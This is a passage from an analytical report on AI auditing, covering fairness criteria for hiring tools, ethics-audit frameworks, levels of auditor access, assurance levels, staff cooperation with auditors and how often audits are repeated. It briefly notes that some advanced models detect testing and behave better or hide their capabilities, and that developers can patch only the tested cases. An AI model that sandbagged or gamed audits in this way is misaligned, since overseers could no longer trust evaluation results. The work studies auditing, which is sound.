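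The impact ratio is more practical to audit than equal opportunity, because an auditor can calculate it without knowing who is qualified. An employer never sees rejected applicants at work, so measuring equal opportunity requires someone to judge their abilities separately, and that judgement may be biased too.

The US government is now in a dispute over these criteria. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how employers should apply the 1978 guidelines to AI hiring tools. In June 2026 the Justice Department's legal advisers concluded that the guidelines were unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the law guarantees equal treatment but not equal outcomes, and that the guidelines push employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. It cites the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut,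 which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination. Taking interviews away from three men to improve a ratio raises the same concern.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the disparate-impact test. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. She thinks the legal test for any screening device should be whether it measures what the job requires.

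Both sides agree that a selection method should relate to the job, but they disagree about who must prove that it does. Under the guidelines, an employer whose method has an adverse impact must show that the method is valid. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume the method valid and allow challenges only to irrational or arbitrary requirements. The supermarket would then hardly need to defend its forklift requirement, even if few of the jobs involved a forklift.

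The government's argument is stronger against changing results by race or sex than against measuring them. An employer who finds a ratio of 0.70 could check whether the licence is necessary and, if not, drop the requirement for everybody. But under the opinion, even a neutral change is discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, so acting on a bias audit could be risky for an employer. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

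The opinion doesn't change the Civil Rights Act or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, National Law Review reports. The Supreme Court is also due to consider disparate-impact liability, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*. If the EEOC rescinds the guidelines, auditors can still calculate the impact ratio, but they will need another reason for the 0.80 threshold.

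### What no imperfect tool can achieve

Some fairness criteria conflict for mathematical reasons. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider scores that estimate the probability that a person has some property, such as being qualified. They examine three conditions, which for the hiring tool would be:

- Among applicants who receive a score of 70 percent, about 70 percent of the men and 70 percent of the women are qualified, and likewise for every other score. This is called calibration.
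- Qualified men and qualified women receive the same average score.
- Unqualified men and unqualified women receive the same average score.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the same share of each group is qualified. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal shares. The theorem also applies to human recruiters who score applicants.

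The worked example shows the conflict. The tool selects 60 percent of qualified applicants and no unqualified ones among both men and women, so its error rates are equal for both sexes. But rejected men are more likely to be qualified (40 of 140, or 29 percent) than rejected women (14 of 79, or 18 percent). A recruiter looking for overlooked talent would therefore do better to search among the rejected men, which would mean treating people with the same result differently because of their sex. The two sides in the COMPAS dispute similarly relied on different fairness conditions.

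Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates for a simpler reason. Let q be the share of a group that is qualified, T the share of qualified applicants the tool selects, and F the share of unqualified applicants it selects. The group's selection rate is then:

T × q + F × (1 − q)

If T and F are the same for men and women, the difference between their selection rates is (T − F) multiplied by the difference in q. It disappears only if the groups are equally qualified or if T equals F, in which case the tool is no better than a lottery. The four-fifths rule allows some difference, but with T at 60 percent in the worked example, a tool with equal error rates reaches 0.80 only if it also selects at least 12 percent of the unqualified applicants, so a tool that falls short could pass by selecting more of them.

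A tool can still meet any one of these criteria and some combinations of them, and the conflict shrinks as the groups become more alike or the tool more accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately don't recommend which criterion to give up. But when there are several measures to choose from, a vendor can usually find one that its tool passes and a critic can usually find one that it fails, so it is important to fix the criterion before anyone sees the results.

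Statistics also can't show why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues prove that situations can seem very different in fairness and still produce identical figures for group, score and outcome. Licensed applicants may do better in one warehouse because the work involves forklifts, and get better reviews in another because managers like people with licences. The table of results could be the same for both, so the auditor would have to visit the warehouses or talk to the staff to tell them apart.

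### Four ways to write ethical criteria

The non-profit ForHumanity writes audit rules that have yes-or-no answers, and it doesn't allow partial certification. Its *Independent Audit of AI Systems* argues that ambiguous rules encourage cautious auditors to presume failure. A rule containing "shall" is compulsory. A company can satisfy a "should" rule by following it or by documenting why it accepted the risk of not doing so. A "may" rule only requires the company to record its choice with the pros and cons. So if testing for career breaks were a "should" rule, the hiring vendor could skip the test, write down its reasons and still be certified.

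Many of the rules concern how a company makes decisions. Under ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems*, an auditor examining a difficult trade-off looks for minutes of the debate, evidence that the company presented both sides without bias, and a statement of the remaining risk. Thresholds are in separate, non-binding guidance, so the rules can be used in many industries. However, two vendors could pass with quite different ideas of how much inequality is acceptable.

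IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard, sets out a design process in which designers ask stakeholders which values a system could support or harm, and consider its consequences, people's duties and the effects on character. They then rank the values and turn them into requirements that engineers can implement. For the hiring tool, respect for applicants' dignity might become a requirement that rejected applicants can ask a person to reconsider, and then a rule that a named recruiter must reply within five working days. An auditor can trace this chain through the project's documents. The method is much less useful for a finished product whose designers kept no such records.

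IEEE's CertifAIEd programme assesses individual AI systems, including finished ones, and can award a certificate. Its criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Assessors decide which requirements apply based on the system's risks, then examine the organisation's evidence. This process is closer to an ordinary audit than IEEE 7000 is, but it gives less attention to values outside those four subjects.

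UNESCO published its Ethical Impact Assessment in 2023 to help put its Recommendation into practice, mainly for public bodies that buy AI. It consists largely of open questions. Officials consider early on whether they need an algorithm at all, a question auditors rarely get to ask when they receive a finished tool. They then work through subjects such as fairness, privacy and human oversight. The assessment has no overall pass mark, so an auditor can check whether the answers are complete and truthful but can't easily say that the system failed.

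| Method | Role of affected people | Treatment of dignity |
|---|---|---|
| ForHumanity's rules | The company must seek varied views, and anyone can comment on the draft rules | Mostly through the ethics committee's documented decisions |
| IEEE 7000 | Stakeholders help identify the values at the start | Designers can turn it into specific requirements |
| CertifAIEd | Mostly indirect, through the organisation's evidence | Only where it overlaps with the four subjects |
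| UNESCO's assessment | Officials identify affected groups and plan how to involve them | Officials can discuss it in words, without a score |

ForHumanity's arrangements for affected people are weaker than they first appear. Its manual calls for ethics committee members with varied backgrounds and experience, but they must support the organisation's moral framework even where they disagree with it. A company can also replace the committee with a single officer if the certification report notes the added risk. UNESCO's assessment gives outsiders more opportunity to comment, although the officials running it still decide what to do with the comments.

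None of these methods measures dignity itself. The reply time in the IEEE example is easy to check, but a recruiter could answer every complaint within five days and still be contemptuous each time. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who calls auditing "an active process of making things auditable". A company could improve the part of a value that the auditor counts and neglect the rest. It would help to interview rejected applicants and to state in the audit opinion that the reply time covers only one aspect of dignity.

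Yes-or-no rules are the most useful of these methods for an employer comparing several vendors. Open questions are better for a public body that hasn't yet worked out what could go wrong. The two also combine well, since officials could use UNESCO's questions to find the important values and then write specific criteria for the auditor.

### Whether disagreement makes ethics impossible to audit

Writing in a journal for professional auditors, Scarpino (2023) asks in *Designing Ethical Systems By Auditing Ethics* how anyone can audit ethics when people's views differ so much between cultures. A sceptic could argue that nobody can, because an audit needs a standard that everyone accepts, people disagree about values, and there is no neutral way to choose a standard.

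People disagree about values, though often less than the argument implies. Few would openly defend rejecting warehouse workers because of their race. Disagreement usually begins when upholding a value requires giving something up or conflicts with another value, as with the three interviews. But countries that agree on a principle can apply it in opposite ways, as with the chatbot and Tiananmen Square.

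An audit needs only a standard that is stated clearly enough to check. The argument wrongly assumes that everyone must also accept it. American and international accounting rules differ, and auditors can check a company's accounts against either. Similarly, Burrows and the Justice Department's lawyers could agree that a tool's impact ratio is 0.70 while disagreeing about whether that is wrong. The sceptic can reply that people expect more from the word "ethical" than consistency with a rulebook. This is a good objection to certifying a product as ethical, but not to a finding on a named criterion.

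Sceptics are largely right that no choice of standard is neutral. Preferring equal opportunity to equal selection rates is a value judgement, and so is letting the vendor decide. But some choices are easier to defend than others, and an elected legislature has a better claim to choose the criterion than a vendor who already knows which test its tool will pass.

ForHumanity leaves much of this choice to governments. Its rules follow each country's laws and "shared moral framework", so socioeconomic status can be a protected category in one place and not in another. Its manual openly states that ForHumanity supports gender equality but will leave it out of the criteria where a country doesn't hold that principle. The hiring tool could then be certified without anyone comparing its results for men and women. The manual justifies this by saying that such questions belong to elected officials,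 but that offers little protection to women in countries that don't hold elections. ForHumanity makes no such exception for its core requirements of governance, oversight, accountability and transparency.

Scarpino, who has worked with ForHumanity, suggests auditing the process instead of imposing one moral code. An auditor would check whether the reviewers have varied perspectives and understand the system, whether they document their decisions, and whether the company monitors the results and learns from them. People with very different values can agree on these requirements. But a diligent committee can still approve a harmful tool. Scarpino also calls respect for inalienable human rights non-negotiable, which is a moral commitment about outcomes that good procedure alone can't guarantee. A process audit therefore needs at least a few criteria about how the system affects people.

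Companies could also publish their value choices. Before the test, the vendor would announce that it had chosen equal opportunity and explain why. Afterwards it would also publish the impact ratio, so that readers who prefer the other criterion could judge the tool by that. This would take little effort and would stop the vendor from waiting for the results and picking whichever measure looked best. It would help applicants less, because they can't ask the supermarket to use a different tool.

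Affected people could also help to choose the criteria. They often know about problems that the company has missed, and they have to live with the consequences of the choice. But consulting them won't resolve the conflict between the three women who would gain an interview and the three men who would lose one. It is also hard to find anyone who can speak for people discouraged from applying. And unless participants have some power over the decision, the company can ignore what they say.

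### The charge of ethics washing

Ethics washing means using ethical language or procedures to improve an organisation's image without changing much of what it does. In 2019, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger criticised the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI as ethics washing. Metzinger had helped write them as a member of an expert group with many industry representatives. The group had replaced its "red lines", absolute limits on uses such as autonomous weapons, with softer wording.

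A company can use an audit in the same way by choosing an easy criterion, passing and advertising the result. Procedural audits are especially vulnerable to this, because producing committee minutes is easier than changing a product. Scarpino acknowledges that ethics audits can seem to go against a company's financial interests, especially when it has to document the results. A company that volunteers for an audit therefore has a reason to keep it lenient.

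How much the charge applies to an audit depends mostly on whether the company could have failed and what would have happened if it had. An audit is more convincing if someone else chose the criteria, the auditor could publish a failure, and the company had to fix the problem or stop making the claim. ForHumanity's system has some useful protections. Its manual makes auditors liable for false assertions of compliance and bars them from selling a client both an audit and help preparing for it within the same year. Certified companies must also follow rules on using the certification mark and the accompanying disclaimer. The option to document a risk and accept it is a weakness, at least when the public can't read the explanation.

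If ethics audits were abandoned because some companies misuse them, there might be nobody to check lawful but unfair practices, such as marking down job applicants for career breaks. The complaint that companies use voluntary audits to argue against regulation is harder to answer, because lobbyists can use even a rigorous audit this way and the auditor has little control over that.

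## How an audit is carried out and how much it can show

Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool has hired an auditor and promised to cooperate. The audit has the same three stages as a financial audit: planning, gathering evidence and reporting. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, interviewed 34 AI auditing practitioners in seven countries between April and August 2022 and found that they mostly follow this order. Of the 23 organisations where the interviewees worked, 18 audited other companies and five had in-house auditors. The interviews also show where audits tend to go wrong.

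### Planning the audit

The auditor and the vendor first settle the audit's scope, meaning the version of the tool, the uses and the period it covers. The vendor would probably prefer to offer its newest version with the factory settings, but the supermarket may still run last year's version, or may have set the tool to favour applicants who live nearby. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the whole.

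Schiff and colleagues found that auditors and clients often renegotiated the scope during the audit, and that external auditors hoped the work would lead to more auditing and consulting. A flexible scope is useful when the auditor finds something unexpected, but it also lets the client steer the auditor elsewhere. One solution would be to let the auditor widen the scope freely and to record in the report each time the client narrows it.

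Next the auditor writes down the criteria, each with its measure and threshold, before seeing any results. Many interviewees complained that no standard tests existed even for bias. One, who worked inside a Canadian company, had planned to define fairness and then measure it, but gave up after reading about the subject.

The plan then matches each criterion to evidence. To check the criterion on names, the auditor might submit 300 pairs of applications. To check whether rejected applicants can find out why, the auditor might read 50 of the vendor's replies and talk to some of the people who received them. Plans often fail because the auditor builds them around the evidence that is easiest to collect. They can also fail if the vendor sees the test applications in advance and adjusts the tool to pass the test.

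### Documents, interviews and tests

The auditor asks for a description of the training data, the record of updates, earlier bias tests and complaints from applicants. These often don't exist. One interviewee described clients where nobody could find the data or the people who had decided on trade-offs. Auditors spent much of their time persuading companies to start keeping basic records. A missing record is good evidence about how the vendor manages the tool, though it doesn't prove that the tool is unfair.

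Documents can also describe what should happen rather than what actually happens. If the vendor's checklist requires a bias test before every update, the auditor should pick five updates at random and ask for the test results.

Interviews help to fill these gaps. A developer may know, for instance, that the tool was trained on the decisions of a single recruiting team. But the vendor may choose its most polished speakers and have a manager sit in, so it is safer for the auditor to pick names from the staff list and see people alone. Auditors in the study talked mainly to technical staff and managers, and seldom to the public or vulnerable groups. An auditor of the hiring tool who did the same would probably never hear about the blind applicants whose forms timed out.

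The tests should use the version and settings that customers use. Suppose the scores differ in nine of the 300 pairs. Before attributing this to the names, the auditor has to submit some applications twice unchanged, because many AI tools give slightly different answers to the same input. If the scores for identical applications differ about as often, the nine pairs are little evidence that names affect the scores. Invented CVs also make the test less reliable when they are tidier than the ones real warehouse workers send.

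How thoroughly auditors could test a model depended on whether the client was able and willing to share the model and the data. Schiff and colleagues found that most of this work went no further than the model's outputs and left out the people and procedures around the model.

### Draft findings, the vendor's response and the opinion

Suppose the auditor writes in a draft that the tool fails on explanations, because 34 of the 50 rejected applicants received only a standard sentence. The vendor replies that 20 of the 34 had applied before it introduced explanations. The auditor checks the dates, confirms this, and corrects the figure to 14 of 30. The tool still fails if the criterion requires an explanation for every rejected applicant.

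The vendor might also ask the auditor to replace "failed" with "could improve". The auditor should refuse, since this would change the judgement rather than correct a fact. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors while protecting the conclusions from their influence. Recording every change and who asked for it would help with both. If the vendor fixes the fault in the meantime, the auditor can test again and report both results.

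The most common mistake in the final opinion is claiming too much. "We found no difference in scores between the paired applications" is a much smaller claim than "the tool does not discriminate". When the vendor withholds evidence, the auditor may have to decline to give an opinion on that criterion. Brundage and colleagues go further and would have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

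### Degrees of access

How much an auditor can conclude depends heavily on what the auditee lets them see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access, which for the hiring tool would be:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black-box") | Submit applications and compare the scores | Why scores differ, and faults that no test application triggers |
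| Some internals ("grey-box") | Also see, for example, how probable the tool considered each possible answer | Most of the calculation |
| All internals ("white-box") | Trace the calculation, search it for weaknesses and retrain a copy | How the vendor built the tool and how customers use it |
| Surroundings ("outside-the-box") | Read the code, training data, documents and internal test results, with help from staff | How the finished tool behaves, unless the auditor can also run it |

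Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than a system's outputs. A tool has far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they miss failures with unusual triggers. They also can't study the parts of a system separately from its outputs alone. A biased model behind a filter that evens out the scores looks just like a fair model until someone removes the filter. A tool can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is still biased, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the cases they contain and leave the rest. Asking a language model why it rejected somebody doesn't help much either, because the reasons it gives often aren't what produced its answer.

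With access to the internals, the auditor can calculate which small changes to an application would move the score most. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether abilities that the developer tried to remove come back. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. If an analyst can't tell from the model's internal state whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against flattery than many harmless answers. Similarly, an auditor could check whether the hiring tool's internal state reveals an applicant's sex. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are still imperfect, so the auditor might find nothing because the analysis was too weak.

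*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that access to a system's outputs is the minimum for an informative audit. Outputs give concrete evidence about the particular system and show how it would behave in practice, and the same test works on any kind of model. Output access also avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs deeper access, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than it might seem to.

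What an auditor needs depends on the criterion. The auditor can check whether names change the score with little more than paired applications. But if the vendor wants an opinion that nothing in its tool puts women at a disadvantage, the auditor needs at least the training data, and preferably access to the tool's internals.

### Trade secrets and security

Companies object that deep access could leak their secrets. A competitor with a copy of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, would have most of the product. If the model is dangerous, a thief could also run it without safeguards. These worries are realistic, since Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have already had research stolen. But companies have an interest in exaggerating the risk. When Google lobbied on the EU AI Act in 2021, it claimed there would always be better ways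 to check an AI system than direct access to source code, which Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to give auditors access to a model without handing it over. An auditor could work through a remote interface that runs any analysis on the model but doesn't let anyone copy its parameters. Or the developer could give the auditor a mock model and mock data for developing tests, then run those tests on the real ones. Neither method is perfectly safe, because an auditor can sometimes reconstruct parameters from other information. Casper and colleagues admit that no one has yet worked out how to design an interface that is both secure and flexible enough. They propose letting developers object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate the dispute.

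It is simpler for auditors to work at the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since rival companies regularly try to hire them.

The auditor also needs protection, and Brundage and colleagues want test environments where the company can't watch or influence the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tested hardware that hides each side's material from the other, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

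A locked room and a confidentiality agreement would probably be enough to protect the hiring vendor. Leaks are a more serious concern for frontier models, where a single one could do lasting damage, but that is a much better reason to supervise access on site than to refuse it.

### Evidence from real organisations

Few researchers have watched an ethics audit from the inside, but Mökander and Floridi spent 12 months following the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and went through an ethics-based audit of its AI in 2021. Earlier research had concentrated on metrics for judging AI systems, but the company's main difficulties were familiar problems of running a large organisation. It struggled to apply the same standards across departments that made their own decisions, to agree on what the audit should cover, to get staff to change how they worked, and to measure whether any of it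 improved results.

This is a detailed account of one big, cooperative company, which also funded Mökander's doctoral studies. It shows that a company like this can go through such an audit. It could not show that the audit left patients or employees better off, because it included no comparable company that had no audit.

The interviews by Schiff and colleagues are broader but less detailed. Very few auditors had clear criteria for whether an audit had succeeded, and the question surprised several of them. Some counted a delivered report as success, others a fall in measured bias or a client that acted on the advice. Auditors did describe real improvements, such as better records and less biased models, but the only evidence for these was the auditors' own accounts. The researchers invited 100 people, found partly through their own contacts, and about a third agreed. The interviews also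 predate ChatGPT and most of the laws on AI audits, so practice may have improved since.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University tried to supply the missing procedure in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They wrote interview questions for everyone from company leaders to the people a system affects, and a scoring table that covers each stage from the first idea to monitoring after launch. The table rates each topic twice, once for how the assessed team worked and once for the results, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The assessor then gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest means the assessor didn't get enough access to judge, which is a sensible option that other schemes could copy.

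The researchers tested the method on two systems. One was a tool for labelling business documents at a large private company, and the other was a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. They interviewed four employees at the company and seven people at the agency. They learned that the company had built its tool largely because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool would work. At the agency, someone who used the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. Both teams had also changed over time, and some interviewees struggled to recall or explain early decisions.

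Six experts then heard a ten-minute presentation and mostly thought the method was sound and usable. But one couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside review. Another worried that the method was less suitable for general-purpose AI.

Kim and colleagues rightly call their evidence early and exploratory. They did not collect the systems' data, documents or performance results, so they tested only half of a method meant to judge both process and outcomes. They interviewed no one who needed housing. The company had already retired its document tool, and it is much easier to find out what went wrong with a project that everyone knows has failed. The accounting firm PwC, which could profit from a market in AI assurance, helped fund the work. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing test would follow similar systems, with and without the method, over several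 years.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves. Each level includes the access granted at lower levels.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Outputs of several versions, some internal information, written statements by the company | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and gaps between documents and practice |
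| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some internals, detailed safety documents, interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release procedure for this model | Problems in parts the auditor didn't sample, and determined concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Years, several million dollars a year | All internals, constant monitoring, the right to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, or tampering with hardware |
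| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident computing records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of 2026. They considered the two highest levels not yet feasible, but thought that quick investment might make them so in 2027. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are rough guesses and that AAL-1 wouldn't qualify as an audit in some other professions, because the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them.

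An auditor with AAL-3 access could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a high level doesn't mean that the company is safe. The levels also combine time, access and breadth, which don't always go together. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, less than a typical AAL-1 audit, and covered a single incident, but they read the agents' reasoning and questioned staff. An auditor should therefore state the days spent and the access given as well as the level.

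The levels deal with safety and security, but similar levels would suit hiring tools too. Submitting test applications for a few weeks would roughly match the first level, and spending several months with the training data, update records and staff would match the second. A small vendor could hardly pay $300,000, so the audits would have to cost much less.

### Why a clean result from a short test is weak evidence

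Suppose that all 300 pairs of applications receive equal scores. If the tool treats a share *p* of such pairs unequally, the chance that 300 random pairs reveal nothing is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If *p* is 1 percent, the chance that the test misses the fault is about 5 percent. An auditor who finds no such case can therefore be fairly confident that the tool mistreats fewer than one applicant in 100 because of their name. In a pool of 1,000 applications, nearly ten people could still be mistreated. The test would miss a fault that affects only one application in 1,000, such as those with a particular foreign qualification, about three times in four. These figures assume that the test applications resemble real ones, and they apply only to names.

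How much a clean result shows also depends on how often the test catches tools with a serious fault. In an invented example, 50 of 100 hiring tools have such a fault. A short test of outputs catches 15 of the faulty tools, or 30 percent, and never raises a false alarm. Of the 85 tools that pass, 35 are faulty, so a clean result lowers the chance of a fault only from 50 percent to 41 percent. If a longer audit with better access catches 90 percent of the faulty tools, also without false alarms, then 5 of the 55 tools that pass are faulty, or 9 percent. The same reasoning applies to any test that misses most faults.

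If the tool repeatedly gives the same CV a lower score under a woman's name, it has failed the criterion, even if the test was short and the auditor could see little of the system. Outsiders with hardly any access can therefore expose faults, but they can seldom show that a system meets the criterion.

Clean results are even weaker evidence because the company or the model may hide things from the auditor. A company can conceal problems more easily during a three-week visit than a three-year one. Some advanced models can also detect when they are being tested, and may then behave better or hide their capabilities. Brundage and colleagues include a search for such behaviour in AAL-2, where the auditor can examine some of the model's internals.

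### Auditors need staff who can speak

Staff can tell an auditor which version customers use, which test results the company left out and whom to ask next. Nine OpenAI researchers talked to METR's investigators after the attack on Hugging Face. News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation.

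OpenAI spoke of a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. But according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

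Korbak says OpenAI told him, in conversation and not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak made every effort to follow them. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. The letter says that Wang asked the IT department to remove this access but it failed to do so, and that Wang accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

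Both accounts could be partly true. If the rules were changing from week to week, Korbak could have acted in good faith and still passed on something OpenAI considered off limits. A company is entitled to punish an employee who gives an auditor secrets outside the agreed terms, and it may have reasons for keeping the details of a dismissal private. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter.

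The effect on future audits depends only partly on who is right. If OpenAI employees hear that a colleague lost his job over contact with an auditor, and don't know what he did wrong, they have good reason to say less to the next auditor. The researchers write that former colleagues are already afraid to speak. The researchers have an interest in saying so, but the fear would be understandable.

They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or give auditors less access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company denied abandoning its safety commitment. Its work with METR continued under a pilot programme, announced on 16 November, that also includes Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover discussions with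 employees and a secure on-site environment.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get access like an employee's. Many safety researchers told NPR that the company's new safety programme falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the programme doesn't meet the pledge, but welcomes it because OpenAI acted voluntarily and the four organisations involved are credible.

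Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Auditors could insist on such terms before they start. The terms could name the subjects staff may discuss, allow conversations without a manager present, and forbid punishment for honest answers within those limits. They could also require the company to tell the auditor if it removes a contact during the audit or soon afterwards. The hiring vendor's auditor needs the same terms, because an engineer who knows that the tool marks down applicants for career breaks may be the only person who can tell the auditor about it.

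## How long a finding holds and when an audit must be repeated

An auditor's finding applies to one version of a system, in one use, over one period, judged against one edition of a standard. If an auditor finds in March 2027 that a hiring tool gives equal scores to applications that differ only in the name, that will always be true of the version on sale that month. The vendor could still cite the finding in 2030 if an applicant sued over a decision made in spring 2027. But a supermarket buying the tool in 2030 needs to know whether the finding applies to the version it is about to install.

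A finding can lapse because time passes. If a nearby factory closes and hundreds of older workers apply for warehouse jobs, an unchanged tool may be ranking people unlike any in the auditor's tests. A finding can also lapse because the system or its use changes, as when the vendor installs a new model or the supermarket starts using the tool to choose managers. Finally, the standard may change, so that a tool that behaves as it did before no longer passes. Only the passage of time is predictable, which is probably why most rules for repeating audits follow the calendar.

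### Comparing the repeat rules

| Rule | Example | Main cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year certificate with yearly surveillance audits | ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | A full audit every three years and a short one in the years between | Anything outside the yearly sample |
| Full audit every year | New York City's law on hiring tools | The same work again, even if nothing has changed | Updates made soon after the audit |
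| Quarterly retests | AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents | Four rounds of testing a year | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| New assessment after a substantial modification | EU AI Act | Unpredictable, and may discourage improvements | Small changes that add up |
| Continuous monitoring | Proposals for frontier developers | Permanent staff and access | Anything the records don't capture |

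The three-year cycle comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying bodies. After a full audit, the certifier carries out a smaller surveillance audit in each of the next two years, then repeats the full audit. European Accreditation's *Question 37.12 ISO 17021-1:2015, clause 9.1.3* (2019), a ruling by the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, requires at least one audit in every calendar year. If an audit slips from December into January, the certifier must document the reason and may have to suspend the certificate. It can't use the delay to postpone the following year's audit.

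Some certifiers have issued one-year certificates instead, so that clients would have to pay for the next audit before getting another certificate. European Accreditation's *Question 51.7 Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) rejects this, because the certificate has to show when the three-year cycle ends. The certifiers' concern was reasonable, since a company with two years left on its certificate has little reason to have the auditor back. A certificate may still state that it depends on yearly surveillance audits, so customers should ask for the date of the last one as well as the expiry date.

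Surveillance audits are cheap because they are short. Secure Controls Framework's *What are ISO 27001 surveillance audit requirements?*, which is about the equivalent certificates for information security, explains that these audits cover a sample of controls, any known failures and changes in the organisation. An auditor might check how the hiring vendor handles complaints in the first year and its update records in the second. If the complaints system broke down just after the first visit, outsiders might not notice until the next full audit.

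A full audit every year, which New York City requires for hiring tools and Illinois requires for frontier developers, leaves less out but can still leave a fault in place for a long time. If faults arise at random moments and the audit catches every one, a fault lasts six months on average before it is found. A supermarket chain that receives 1,000 applications a month would receive 6,000 in that time. Testing every quarter would cut the average to six weeks and 1,500 applications. Real audits miss some faults, so the true figures would be higher.

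### AIUC-1 and quarterly retests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which take actions as well as giving answers. The hiring vendor could apply for a certificate if its tool also emailed applicants and booked interviews. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, includes the standard's text. The standard requires outside experts to test the agent at least every three months for harmful outputs (including bias), invented facts, unauthorised actions and answers outside its remit. The requirement on harmful outputs sets no maximum failure rate, so a reader needs the test results as well as the certificate.

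In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants teamed up with AIUC to offer a joint certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the accountants' established examination of a company's security and related controls. Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*) calls the combination a promising step, partly because of the quarterly retests. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, and so has an interest in the market growing.

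Accredited outside auditors check the controls that AIUC-1 requires, but AIUC itself writes the standard, runs the recurring technical tests, decides who passes and issues the certificates. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence", a risk that also applies to its own certificate.

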